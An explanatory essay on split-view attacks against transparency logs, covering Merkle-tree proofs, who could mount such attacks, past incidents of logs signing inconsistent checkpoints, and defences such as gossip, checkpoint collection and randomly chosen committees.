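# Split-view attacks on transparency logs and the witnesses that guard against them

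## What is a transparency log, and what is a split view?

A transparency log is a public list that only grows. The organisation that runs it, the log operator, adds entries at the end, and short cryptographic proofs let outsiders check that the operator hasn't changed or removed any. Engineers first deployed such logs over a decade ago, in Certificate Transparency, for the certificates that identify websites. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, engineers now also use them for software releases and AI models. A split view is an attack in which the operator shows one version of the list to a chosen victim and another to everyone else. Each version looks sound to the people who see it.

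### Why a signature is not enough

Browsers, phones and package managers decide what to accept by checking signatures. The client (the software or device doing the checking) holds an authority's public key and accepts anything with a valid signature from the matching secret key. The signature proves that somebody used the secret key, but not who used it or what else they signed. A thief who has copied the key, or an insider with access to it, can sign one extra item and deliver it to one person, and nobody else will have a reason to look at it. Möller, of the company Glasklar Teknik, starts his description of Sigsum, a log for signatures, by asking how people who depend on signed files would find out that someone had stolen or misused the key.

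The same problem arises with any central service that people have to trust. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, by the software engineer Valsorda, describes a directory where people look up one another's encryption keys by email address. Its users have to trust the current operator, whoever controls the service in future, and the security practices of both. A malicious operator or a hacker could give false keys to a few targeted victims with almost no chance of being noticed.

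With a transparency log, the client requires both a valid signature and proof that the item is in the public log. A forger who wants the client to accept a bad item must therefore put it where anyone can read it. A monitor reads all the entries and looks for ones that should not be there. As Möller says, this does not stop an attacker with a stolen key from hurting users on the first day. The aim is to detect such attacks, which may also deter them. The operator stakes its reputation on every entry, as Valsorda writes in *Modern Transparency Logs*, and in exchange the client can accept an item now and leave the slow work of checking it to others.

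One example is the Go Checksum Database, which Google runs for the programming language Go. Google logs the name, version and hash (a short fingerprint) of every package version that its download service encounters. When a programmer fetches a package, the Go tool verifies a proof that the package is in the log before continuing. The programmer never reads the log, but package authors can read it themselves or use a service that monitors it and alerts them when something new appears under their name.

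Under *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, a monitor fetches the operator's latest signed statement about the log, verifies the signature, downloads all the entries, inspects them, and confirms that they match what the operator signed. It then repeats the process for each batch of new entries. The log does not detect bad entries itself, so it protects people only if someone monitors it.

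Certificate Transparency lets a browser accept an operator's signed promise to add a certificate, with the proof to follow. In the newer logs, Valsorda notes, the client checks the actual proof. The example below assumes a client of that kind.

### A log with four entries

Suppose a log holds four entries, A, B, C and D, each perhaps the fingerprint of a software release. The operator arranges them in a Merkle tree, which is a binary tree of hashes. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the common SHA-256), and nobody can in practice find two different inputs that give the same output. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains.

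```
          abcd              root  = H(ab, cd)
         /    \
       ab      cd           ab = H(a, b),  cd = H(c, d)
      /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d         a = H(A),  b = H(B), ...
     |    |  |    |
     A    B  C    D         entries
```

H(a, b) means the hash of a and b joined end to end. Real logs put one prefix byte before entries and another before pairs of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, so the root identifies the full list and its order. Before the operator added D, hash c was unpaired, and the root of the three-entry tree was abc = H(ab, c).

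An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. Suppose a client has received C and knows the root abcd. The operator, or whoever delivers C, supplies C's position and two hashes, [d, ab]. The client hashes C to get c, computes cd = H(c, d) and then H(ab, cd), and compares the result with the root. If they match, C is in the list, because a false entry would need a hash collision to produce the same root. The client does not need to see A, B or D to check this.

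A consistency proof shows that a later tree only adds entries to an earlier one. Suppose the client remembers the three-entry root abc and now receives the four-entry root abcd. Under the rule given by Laurie and colleagues, the proof is [c, d, ab]. The client checks that H(ab, c) equals the old root and that H(ab, H(c, d)) equals the new one. Since both calculations use the same ab and c, the first three entries cannot have changed, and d is the only addition.

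Both kinds of proof stay short as the log grows. A consistency proof for a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes. For 20,852,163 entries, that is at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, so a small device can check a log too large for it to store.

All of this depends on the client having the right root hash, which it gets from a checkpoint, the log's signed statement of its size and root hash at one moment. (Certificate Transparency calls this a "signed tree head".) *Transparency Log Checkpoints* specifies a format in which the operator signs three lines of text, in this order: the log's name, the number of entries and the root hash. More lines are allowed, but the specification discourages them because monitors cannot audit what they contain. The client often receives the checkpoint in a bundle with the entry's position and the hashes of the inclusion proof. Valsorda's directory works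 this way, and his client can verify the bundle with the log's public key without contacting the log again.

The specification also forbids the operator from signing a checkpoint that is inconsistent with an earlier one from the same log, a rule that cryptography alone does not enforce. Two checkpoints are inconsistent if nobody can construct a consistency proof from one to the other.

### Two histories from one log

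Suppose the operator breaks that rule. The log has three entries, A, B and C, and everyone, including the victim, holds the honest checkpoint with root abc. The operator wants the victim to accept X, a doctored release, without anyone else seeing it. So it adds D as the fourth entry in the public copy of the log, and X as the fourth entry in a private copy that it serves only to the victim. It signs a checkpoint for each copy.

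| | What the public receives | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, X |
| Root at size 4 | abcd = H(ab, H(c, d)) | abcx = H(ab, H(c, x)) |
| Inclusion proof for the fourth entry | [c, ab] | [c, ab] |
| Consistency proof from size 3 | [c, d, ab] | [c, x, ab] |

Every check passes on both sides. The victim hashes X to get x, combines it with c and then with ab, and gets abcx, the root in a checkpoint with a genuine signature. The inclusion proof consists of the same two hashes that prove D to the public. The victim also remembers the earlier root, abc, and confirms that the new tree extends it, since H(ab, c) gives abc and H(ab, H(c, x)) gives abcx. Meanwhile a monitor, which never receives X, downloads A, B, C and D, finds nothing wrong, rebuilds the tree and gets the signed root, abcd.

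The operator cannot join the two histories again. At size 4, the roots abcd and abcx differ, and a log that has added no entries must keep the same root. Suppose the public log then adds a fifth entry, E, so that its root becomes H(abcd, e). To persuade the victim that this tree extends the one containing X, the operator would need a hash y for which H(abcx, y) = H(abcd, e). The inputs differ in their first half, so finding such a y would mean finding a hash collision. Adding X to the public log afterwards would not reconcile the histories either, because the public log would then be A, B, C, D, X, while the victim's log has X in fourth place.

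From then on the operator has to keep the victim on the false branch. It can copy D, E and all later entries into the private copy after X, so the victim's log looks as busy as the real one, but it must sign a separate checkpoint each time and answer each of the victim's requests from the right copy. Letting even one public checkpoint reach the victim can expose the operator. If that checkpoint has the same size as one the victim already holds but a different root, anyone can verify the fraud from the pair, because the operator signed both. If the sizes differ, the victim asks for a consistency proof that the operator cannot produce, and a full copy of the entries then shows that the two checkpoints conflict.

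This burden exists only if the client keeps a checkpoint from one check to the next. A client that checks each bundle in isolation is a much easier target, because the operator can show it the false branch once, have it accept X, and return it to the public branch an hour later without the client detecting a contradiction.

### The definition

*Witness* (2025), the documentation for open-source log software, defines a split view as a log presenting two views of its data where neither is a prefix of the other. For example, a log presents a split view if it shows one person the entries A, B, C, D and another person A, B, C, X. Showing one person A, B, C and another A, B, C, D is not a split view, because the shorter list is just an earlier state of the same log.

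Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, turn this into a formal game, in the usual manner of cryptographic proofs. An adversary plays the log operator and deals with any number of honest clients. It can offer a client a new checkpoint, and it can offer a client an entry with an inclusion proof. The game keeps two records. One holds every entry that a client has accepted, with the checkpoint against which the client verified it. The other holds every checkpoint that any client has accepted. At the end the adversary names a list of entries L. It wins if the records contain an accepted entry m, verified against a checkpoint S₀, and an accepted checkpoint S₁, such that

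- S₁ describes a log at least as large as S₀ does,
- L is the list of entries to which S₁ commits, and
- m is not in L.

A protocol resists split-view attacks if every adversary with realistic computing power (formally, polynomial time) wins the game with only negligible probability. In the example, the operator wins because the victim accepted X against the checkpoint with root abcx, someone else accepted the checkpoint with root abcd, both have size 4, and X is not among A, B, C and D. The condition on size protects honest operators, since an older, smaller checkpoint may lack an entry only because the operator had not yet added it. The definition is narrower than the everyday one because it counts a fork only when some client has relied on an entry that is missing elsewhere. An operator that issues two diverging checkpoints does not win if nobody ever checks an entry against them, though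 it still breaks its duty.

Meiklejohn and colleagues describe two other properties alongside this one. Append-only security means that nobody can produce a valid consistency proof between two checkpoints unless the earlier list is the beginning of the later one. Membership security means that nobody can produce a valid inclusion proof for an entry that is not in the log. The operator in the example violated neither property, because they stop it from contradicting itself to any one client, which it never tried to do.

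They therefore conclude that the operator can always mount the attack on a client that deals only with the log, by keeping a separate log for each client and running each one honestly. The log containing A, B, C and X might be the one everybody sees, or it might be shown only to the victim. The victim receives exactly the same bytes in both cases, so any test it runs on them gives the same result. Faster computers and longer keys don't help, and neither does downloading the whole log and reading every entry, because the victim gets A, B, C and X either way.

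Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in their specification that a log can evade the auditing they describe by showing inconsistent views to different clients, and that each log must therefore be treated as a trusted third party. This conflicts with the system's purpose, which was to reduce trust. They leave the remedy to other work. Any remedy has to give the client information about the log from a source other than the operator, either other clients who compare checkpoints (gossip) or outside parties who sign a checkpoint only if it extends the last one they signed (witnesses).

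### The approval log

The same design could govern AI hardware. In this proposed scenario, a chip would run only what an authority has approved, such as particular firmware or a licence to train a model above a certain size. The chip would require the authority's signature and proof that the approval appears in a public approval log. The chip would be the client, and rival companies, foreign governments and independent researchers could act as monitors by reading every approval. An authority that controlled the log, or a state that could compel its operator, might give one data centre a secret approval and show monitors a list that omitted it. The secret approval might be for firmware that lifts a limit or disables a rival's machines. A chip in a rack would also tend to receive information about the log through a single network connection that someone else controls, which puts it close to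 the worst case above, the client with only one source.

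## Who could mount a split view, and has it happened?

In the four-entry example, the operator could already get a valid signature on X and keep the victim cut off from the public log. A real attacker has to arrange both. It needs the authority's signing key (or a way to make the authority use it), the log's signing key, and control of the path by which the victim receives data.

### What the attacker must control

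An attacker who has only the authority's key must put X where monitors can read it if the client demands proof of logging. After a talk on software updates, a listener objected that anyone who forces a developer to sign a release would also force them to log it. Nils, a Sigsum developer, replied that the coerced signature would then be visible in the log. To keep X secret, the attacker must also control the log's key and use it to sign a checkpoint for a private copy of the log.

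A split-view attack on some logs requires only one key. In the directory of encryption keys from the previous section, the operator both supplies the entries and signs the checkpoints, so the attack needs no one else's signature. Certificate Transparency is harder to attack because browsers require promises from at least two logs before they accept a certificate. According to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015), an attacker needs to steal the keys of one certificate authority and two logs, or coerce them into signing. Browsers trust hundreds of certificate authorities, directly or indirectly, and any of them would be enough, so the attacker can pick the one with the worst security.

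The attacker also needs a path to the victim. Syta and colleagues consider a compromised home or office network, or an internet provider under an authoritarian state. An attacker there can block every honest log server and stay hidden as long as the victim never connects from anywhere else. A laptop that travels is therefore hard to keep on a false branch for long, unlike a server that stays in one place. If the client asks the log directly for proofs, the log operator already has the path, provided it can recognise the victim by account or network address. If the proof comes bundled with the download, as in Sigsum, the attacker must control the download servers or the network instead. Nils assumes an attacker who controls the release key, the whole distribution system, the log server and some of the witnesses.

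### Operators, intruders and states

| | Dishonest operator | Intruder with stolen keys | State with a secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority's signature | Needs an accomplice, unless it is also the authority | Must steal a second key | May order the authority to sign |
| Log's signature | Has it | Has it until the operator changes the key | May order the operator to sign |
| Path to the victim | Has it if the client contacts the log directly | Must break into a network or download server | May order a network provider to redirect traffic |
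| Who else knows | Some of its own staff | Possibly nobody | Staff at each company, under a duty of silence |

The intruder is the hardest of these for the log's operator to catch. Someone who has copied the log's key can run the false branch on a separate machine, leaving no record of the false checkpoints on the real server. Syta and colleagues point out that the legitimate operator may not know this is happening, so the operator's honesty is no protection. Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitor, mentions in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) one log whose private key was compromised in 2020.

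A state can order companies to cooperate instead of breaking in, but only companies in its jurisdiction. If the authority, the log operator and the victim's network provider are in three different countries, the state needs help from the other two governments or has to resort to theft. It also has to involve engineers and lawyers at each company, any of whom might leak, refuse or go to court. Attacking an approval log for AI hardware could be much easier if the authority, the log operator and the data centre were all in one country, since one government could then give orders to all three.

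### One victim or a whole country

*Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the attack with a government that intercepts its own citizens' connections. This takes much more work than deceiving one person, because the attacker must serve the false branch to millions of devices for as long as it wants to stay hidden. It also leaves more traces. Every device that keeps its checkpoints stores signed evidence of the fraud. When people travel, foreigners visit, or residents route their traffic abroad, a false checkpoint can get out of the country or a genuine one can get in.

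The national attacker does have one advantage, because everyone inside the border sees the same branch. Their checkpoints are consistent with each other, so only a comparison with a checkpoint from outside the border can reveal the split.

When the attack has a single target, the false checkpoint may exist only on the victim's machine. If X is doctored software, it can delete the checkpoint that got it accepted. The attacker may also physically hold the device, in which case no one else sees the checkpoint.

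### Has anyone been forced to sign?

The oldest of the three usual examples dates from 2011, when intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued over 500 false certificates, including ones for google.com and microsoft.com. According to connected.app, a vendor's guide, the certificates circulated for weeks until a user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome and posted about it online. Although nobody had compelled DigiNotar to issue them, Syta and colleagues cite the case as one where state repression was the motive and the victims' own internet providers could not be trusted. The attackers needed only a valid signature and a path to the victims, because browsers did not yet require certificates to appear in a log. The case became one of the main arguments for building such logs. Dahlberg (2026), in *Follow up from weekly meet*, a message to the Sigsum mailing list, thinks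 that logging could have shortened the attack, and asks what would have happened if the attacker had been stealthier.

In 2016 the US government tried to make Apple sign special software for a single iPhone. The FBI held the locked phone, which had been used by one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed. In February a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a version that would let the FBI try passcodes without limit and without the phone erasing its data. Apple contested the order. The government withdrew its demand in March after getting into the phone with outside help, so the courts never settled whether the order was lawful.

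No log was involved, and the order was public from the start. If iPhones had required proof of logging, the FBI would have had to let Apple publish the special version or else obtain a false checkpoint too. Dahlberg includes the case for this reason, and because the isolated phone could not have compared checkpoints with anyone. A false checkpoint would have been a technically smaller request than the one the FBI made. The order required Apple to write new software, while a log operator only has to run its existing software on a second copy of the list. None of these cases tested whether a court would order that.

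Other orders to Apple have been secret. In January 2014 its chief executive, Tim Cook, told ABC News, "We have a gag order on us right now" (MacAnorak, 2026, *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*). The British case better shows how long such secrecy lasts. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the UK government had served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups, only on the user's devices. Apple stopped offering the option to new UK users that month. According to Singh's *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access*, Britain dropped the first demand after American objections and later issued another that covered only British users. In 2026 Apple challenged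 the new notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears such cases.

Companies generally may not confirm that they have received such a notice, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains, and ministers also refused to confirm this one. The tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026, stating that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports the government's reply that the notice only requires Apple to maintain an ability it has used lawfully for years, and that strict safeguards apply. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and its content remains secret. Martin writes that the main hearing will be in the first half of 2027. The anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability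 notice* (2026) says only that the parties are likely to agree arrangements aimed at that period. It adds that existing British users still have the option, although Apple will eventually require them to turn it off.

As far as outsiders know, the UK wanted access to data, not a signature on false software. No log was involved here either. Still, official silence lasted 21 months, though the press had the story from the beginning. Anyone in Britain who tried to turn the option on could also see Apple's response. An order about one person's phone would have had no such visible effect, which suggests that the orders we hear about are disproportionately the broad ones.

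### Logs that have contradicted themselves

Logs have signed inconsistent checkpoints several times. In May 2016 Google announced that Chrome would stop relying on a log run by Izenpe to accept new certificates. The reason, Sleevi (2016) wrote in *Upcoming CT Log Removal*, was that the log had presented two conflicting views of its tree at different times, which in cryptographic terms is a split view. This happened because Izenpe had used one key for both its production log and a test log.

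The failure of Venafi's log on 28 February 2017 is better documented. Amazon's storage service broke down that day, and Venafi's backups stopped at 17:36 GMT. At 18:42 the log signed a checkpoint for 90,167 entries. Amazon's automatic scaling then shut down the machine, and that evening Venafi restored the log from the last good backup, which lacked the newest entries. At 22:22 the restored log signed a checkpoint for 90,161 entries that was not an earlier state of the same list. Venafi noticed and stopped the server after about two minutes, but nine monitors, including Ayer's, had already received the bad checkpoint. Ayer (2017) published both checkpoints the same day in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, along with the log's failed attempt at a consistency proof.

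The discussion that followed was about whether a log should lose its trusted status over an accident. Laurie, one of the designers of Certificate Transparency, argued for leniency if every certificate in the bad tree was also in the good one, merely in a different order, because Venafi would then have hidden nothing and would have met the intent of the system. Sleevi answered that outsiders could not establish this from the checkpoints. An operator could promise to include a certificate just after signing the bad checkpoint and then leave it out of the repaired tree, and nobody would know until the certificate turned up somewhere. Ayer objected that every program that received the bad checkpoint would keep raising an alarm, and that if Venafi were given an exception, software could no longer verify the log on its own. I think Ayer and Sleevi have the stronger case, because a rule that excuses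 accidents also lets a dishonest operator claim one when caught.

Trust Asia's 2021 log failed in a similar way on 4 November 2020. It signed a checkpoint for 228,935 entries with a root hash that did not match the public log's at that size. The public log had passed that size two weeks earlier and now had about 454,600 entries. Ayer (2020) reported the mismatch the same day in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*. Kurt Roeckx, who collects checkpoints, found that the log had signed the mismatched checkpoint within a third of a second of a genuine one. Trust Asia explained that it had cloned its production system for stress tests and then connected a test machine to the production system by mistake. Chrome decided to retire the affected logs.

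Outsiders mostly had to take Trust Asia's word for the cause. Trust Asia reported that the test machine went online at about 21:40 Chinese time, but the timestamp on the stray checkpoint is more than an hour earlier. The reported time may just be imprecise because the report was hurried, and nobody in the discussion raised the discrepancy.

Outsiders could check the cause when DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log failed in June 2021, though the failure was not a split view. Ayer's monitor found that the log's signed root did not match its 65,569,149 entries, and he traced the fault to a single entry. He then flipped each bit of that entry's correct hash in turn until he got a hash that was in the tree. One wrong bit, probably from a hardware error or a cosmic ray, had caused the mismatch. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, wrote that Google's monitoring had also detected the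 problem.

### No known attack, and few people looking

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate split view of a transparency log. In a 2025 talk summing up nine years of running his monitor, Ayer attributed the failures to innocent operational mistakes, although the checks exist to catch malicious logs.

One explanation is that attackers have had easier options. Browsers accept a log's promise to include a certificate, so somebody with a stolen log key can sign a false promise without building a second tree. Often attackers don't need even a false promise, because they have little reason to forge a second history if the victim isn't checking the log. Somebody intercepted the traffic of jabber.ru, a chat service, in a data centre, and Dahlberg writes that monitoring the certificate logs would have revealed the attack much sooner.

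The other explanation is that monitors would miss a competent attack. They caught Venafi and Trust Asia because the faulty servers sent them the bad checkpoints. A deliberate attacker would send the false branch only to its victim. Google's monitor checks the consistency of each log's tree in near real time (Acer 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*), but a dishonest log can keep serving Google the public copy.

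Few others are checking the certificate logs. In a January 2026 discussion under Valsorda's *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026), Ayer noted that one long-running monitor had shut down and that Google's feed of checkpoints was not reliable enough to replace direct checks. Roeckx, whose collection had helped explain the Trust Asia failure, said he would probably give up part of his monitoring because he no longer had the resources to keep up.

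The absence of publicly known attacks is weak evidence that none happened if each attack was unlikely to be exposed. Suppose there had been ten deliberate split views, each with a 1 in 100 chance of becoming public. The chance of all ten staying hidden would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so a clean record would be almost as likely with ten attacks as with none. If each attack had an even chance of exposure, the chance of all ten staying hidden would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and a clean record would be strong evidence that the attacks never happened. Nobody has measured the real chance of exposure, but for an attack on a single isolated device it is probably much closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in 2.

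## Can clients detect a split view by comparing what they see?

A split view lasts only as long as the operator can keep the two sets of checkpoints apart. Gossip is meant to bring them together by having browsers, web servers, monitors or friends with phones exchange the checkpoints they hold. They don't have to trust each other about where a checkpoint came from, because the log signs each one.

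### From two checkpoints to a proof

Suppose Alice is the victim in the four-entry example and Bob reads the public log. They send each other their latest checkpoints. Each verifies the log's signature on the checkpoint they receive and discards the checkpoint if the signature is invalid. Then they compare the checkpoints' tree sizes.

If both checkpoints have size 4, the two signed roots, abcx and abcd, are enough to prove the fraud to anyone with the log's public key. Certificate Transparency's checkpoints also include a timestamp, and Chuat and colleagues consider a later checkpoint that describes a smaller log to be equally good evidence.

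If Bob's log has already grown to five entries, with root H(abcd, e), one of the clients must request a consistency proof from the log. If the log is honest, it returns the proof, and they can discard the smaller checkpoint because the larger one will expose any conflict the smaller one could have.

A dishonest operator can't construct the proof, so it sends a false one or doesn't answer. Alice and Bob then have good reason to suspect the log but little evidence to convince anyone else. Silence could be an ordinary outage, and a false proof isn't signed, so they could have made it up themselves. Chuat and colleagues therefore use two kinds of alarm. An inconsistency message contains the conflicting checkpoints, and whoever receives it can stop trusting the log at once. A warning is used when the log is only known to be silent, out of date or returning invalid proofs, and the recipient must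 contact the log and confirm the problem before passing the warning on.

A monitor with a full copy of the public log can turn the warning into proof. It hashes the first four public entries to get abcd, then shows that H(abcd, e) is the root the operator signed at size 5. The first four entries of the signed log therefore have the root abcd, but Alice has the operator's signature on abcx for size 4. If Alice's checkpoint is the larger one, the monitor has to wait until the public log reaches that size. A careful operator could avoid signing checkpoints of the same size on both branches. Gossip between clients would then produce only warnings, unless the checkpoints also reached someone who had the entries.

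### Browsers and web servers as messengers

Browsers rarely talk to each other directly, but they often visit the same websites, so Chuat and colleagues use the web server to pass checkpoints between them. A browser attaches a checkpoint to its request, and the server replies with one it has stored. The server may later send the first browser's checkpoint to a visitor from another country. These messages travel inside the encrypted connection rather than in the opening handshake. Parts of the handshake were unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could have seen which browsers exchange checkpoints and attacked only the others.

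In the simplest version, each browser and server stores only the largest checkpoint it has seen. Whenever two parties have checkpoints of different sizes, both ask the log for a consistency proof, which puts a heavy load on the log. In the improved version, each message contains two checkpoints and the proof that connects them. The server stores these messages by log size and looks for one that matches the browser's checkpoint, so the browser usually gets its proof from the server instead of the log.

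Chuat and colleagues simulated a year of web traffic in 112 countries, using a 24-hour record of real connections from a Swiss academic network. About 2.5 million browsers (0.1% of the simulated users) and 287 popular web servers gossiped. The simple version added log requests equal to 8.58% of the browsers' encrypted connections. Sending the proofs along with the checkpoints cut this to 0.0058%, or from 600,000 requests every two hours to about 400. A browser needed only a few kilobytes of storage, and a server with two years of messages needed less than 16 megabytes.

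By the end of a two-hour update period, 74% of browsers in the simple version and 70% in the improved version had a checkpoint from the last 24 hours. Even with google.com as the only gossiping server, the figures were 67% and 64%, though one company would then carry everybody's messages. Without gossip, more than 78% of the browsers that remembered which certificates they had checked had a checkpoint over a day old. The simulation measured how quickly honest checkpoints spread and did not include an attacker. Detection also depends on the victim reaching at least one gossiping server that the attacker doesn't control.

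### Three channels in the IETF draft

*Gossiping in CT* continued this work. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The draft proposed three channels, which Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues (2018) briefly describe in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip*.

In one channel, which is close to the design above, browsers and web servers exchange recent checkpoints. The draft calls this pollination. A log could track visitors by signing a new checkpoint for each one, so log policies limit how many checkpoints an operator may issue in a given period.

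When a browser returns to a website, it can also send back the certificates and logging promises it previously received for that site. If an attacker impersonated the site on Monday and the browser reaches the real server on Friday, the site's owner receives a certificate they never requested. This reveals little about the user, since the owner can already see the visit. This method fails if the attacker stays in the path, because the evidence then goes to the impostor.

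In the last channel, users who are willing to give up some privacy send what they have seen to an auditor they trust. The auditor can compare reports from many people, but it also learns which sites they visit.

### Collecting checkpoints in transit

Dahlberg and colleagues designed a system to protect browsers without making them gossip. A router or switch copies any packet that carries an unencrypted checkpoint and forwards the original unchanged. A separate machine, the challenger, gathers the copies and later requests proof from the log that they are consistent with checkpoints the challenger fetches itself. It sends the request through an anonymity network such as Tor, so the log's operator can't tell which router it is paired with or which branch would match its copies. The operator therefore has to show every challenger the same history, or one of them will detect the split.

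The attacker also mustn't be able to find out which routers are collecting. An attacker might flood a router with checkpoints to see whether it slows down. Dahlberg and colleagues built the copying step on two kinds of equipment and tested it at up to 10 gigabits per second. A programmable network card showed no slowdown on ordinary checkpoint packets, even when they made up all the traffic, but showed a small constant difference with tiny packet fragments. A Linux machine using a single processor core slowed down above 2 gigabits per second, but five cores could handle the full 10.

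To estimate coverage, the researchers traced routes for 20 days from about 3,500 networks, which together hold 40% of all addresses under IPv4, the older internet protocol. If the 32 largest networks in an independent ranking collected checkpoints, they would cover 58.1% of the measured addresses on routes to a log at NORDUnet, the Nordic research network, but only 31.6% on routes to Google. Traffic to Google crosses fewer networks because Google has servers close to most users. An attacker can get the same advantage by renting a machine near the victim, so the lower figure is the better guide to a real attack. The routes barely changed over the 20 days, so an unprotected client would probably stay unprotected for weeks.

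The design relies on clients fetching checkpoints without encryption, while the rest of the internet was moving towards it. The researchers argued that checkpoints are public and so don't need secrecy. They conceded that an attacker who fully isolates a client defeats their scheme and every other scheme that compares checkpoints after clients have received them.

### Why the web hardly used any of this

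In 2018 Dahlberg and colleagues quoted an assessment that gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild", and Meiklejohn and colleagues repeated it in 2020. They blamed designs that required large changes to the internet's infrastructure, cooperation among many parties, or a blockchain.

The way browsers use the logs creates a privacy problem. A checkpoint is the same for everyone and reveals nothing about the person who has it. But a browser that accepts logging promises may never fetch a checkpoint, and each promise belongs to one certificate, so it identifies the website. To get from the promise to a checkpoint, the browser must request an inclusion proof, and the request reveals the site the user visited to whoever answers it. The privacy problem is worst when the log can't prove that it included the certificate, because the promise itself is then the evidence, and reporting it reveals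 the visit. Chuat and colleagues considered sending the promise back only to the server that supplied it, but that server may be the attacker's. They concluded that the browser should ask for the user's consent.

An attacker who controls the victim's only connection can also block gossip and any warning. If the attacker owned a data centre, matching views of the log among the chips there would not rule out a split view, because the attacker could show them all the same false branch.

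Gossip is also hard to get started because neither browsers nor websites benefit from supporting it until the other does. Browsers update automatically, but Chuat and colleagues note that administrators usually have to update servers by hand.

Messaging apps have had similar trouble with the logs where they publish users' encryption keys. *Consistency-or-Die*, a 2024 paper by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, reports that Apple's iMessage relied on gossip, which gave weak protection because users had no good channel outside Apple's control. WhatsApp published its log's state in Amazon storage with a five-year retention period, which meant trusting another central party. Zoom said it would work with outside auditors in future.

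### What Chrome does instead

Chrome audits a small random sample of the logging promises it receives by checking whether each promised entry is in Google's copy of the logs. To protect privacy, Chrome sends only the first part of the entry's hash, and Google returns all the known hashes that begin the same way. Chrome then looks for a match on the user's device and, if there is none, reports the certificate and the promise to Google.

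This can expose an operator that promised to log a certificate but left it out of the copy it served to Google. It can also catch this kind of split view without anyone comparing checkpoints, if Chrome happens to check the relevant promise and can reach Google.

A brief attack on one person will probably go undetected. If a browser checked one connection in 10,000, an attacker who used a false certificate for 100 connections would have a 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, chance of avoiding a check. An attacker in the network path can also block the lookup. Chrome's audit would miss a log operator that showed the certificate to Google but hid it from the website's owner, because the promised entry would be in Google's copy of the log. The audit doesn't directly protect other software, and outsiders have to trust Google to answer correctly and act on the reports.

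Dahlberg and colleagues also mention a 2017 proposal for Chrome in which a trusted party would push the same verified series of checkpoints to every browser. That would protect users from a dishonest log as long as the trusted party treated all users alike.

### Committees of randomly chosen users

The designs above need some way for messages to bypass the attacker. Brorsson and colleagues instead let a possibly dishonest operator carry all the messages. The operator can withhold a user's signature but can't forge one.

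The protocol runs in rounds. The operator sends every user a signed view of the log. Each user then enters a private lottery by applying a function to their secret key and a public random number for the round. Only that user can compute the result, but anyone can verify it. If the result is below a set threshold, the user is on that round's committee. Nobody else knows this until the member reveals it, so an attacker can't choose members to hack or bribe in advance.

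Committee members sign the view they received and send their signatures to the operator, which passes them on to everyone. A user accepts the view only if enough valid committee members have signed it and none has signed a different one. Otherwise the user quits the protocol for good. The protocol guarantees that two honest users have only a negligible chance of accepting different views in the same round. It does not guarantee that they will receive a view, and an operator can force everyone to quit by withholding signatures.

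The limit on dishonest users follows from a short calculation. Let H be the number of honest active users, M the number that the attacker controls, and p the chance of being on the committee. If the operator is honest, about pH honest members sign the same view. The attacker's best plan for a split is to show one view to half the honest users and another to the rest, while its own members sign both. Each view then gets about p(H/2 + M) signatures. A threshold can separate the two cases only if H/2 + M is less than H, so M must be less than H/2. The attacker must therefore control fewer than a third of active users. (One passage in the paper allows any M below H, but the paper's own analysis of split views rules that out.)

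For example, take a billion users, of whom 600 million are honest, 200 million are dishonest and 200 million are silent. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being on the committee, an honest operator can expect about 6,000 signatures on its view, while each side of a split gets about 5,000. The lottery adds random variation, so a larger committee gives a clearer separation. Brorsson and colleagues calculated how many signatures a user should require in a population of a billion with 20% silent:

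| Dishonest share of all users | Signatures for a failure chance of about 2⁻⁸⁰ | Signatures for about 2⁻²⁵⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 944 | 3,133 |
| 5% | 1,306 | 4,329 |
| 10% | 2,152 | 7,141 |
| 15% | 4,260 | 14,145 |
| 20% | 12,584 | 41,816 |

Based on tests on an iPhone 12, a phone would need an estimated 24 seconds to check the signatures and lottery results for 12,584 members, and about 80 seconds for 41,816. That would be acceptable once a day, but not every time somebody opened an app.

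Attacks on a single person, which ordinary gossip has the most trouble catching, are the easiest for this protocol to stop. Everyone else has the public view, so only the attacker's own committee members will sign the victim's false one. In the example, that is about 2,000 signatures, far below any threshold between 5,000 and 6,000. The victim's device can detect the shortfall even if the attacker controls its only connection. But it may not be able to prove the attack to anyone else, because a network failure could also cause missing signatures.

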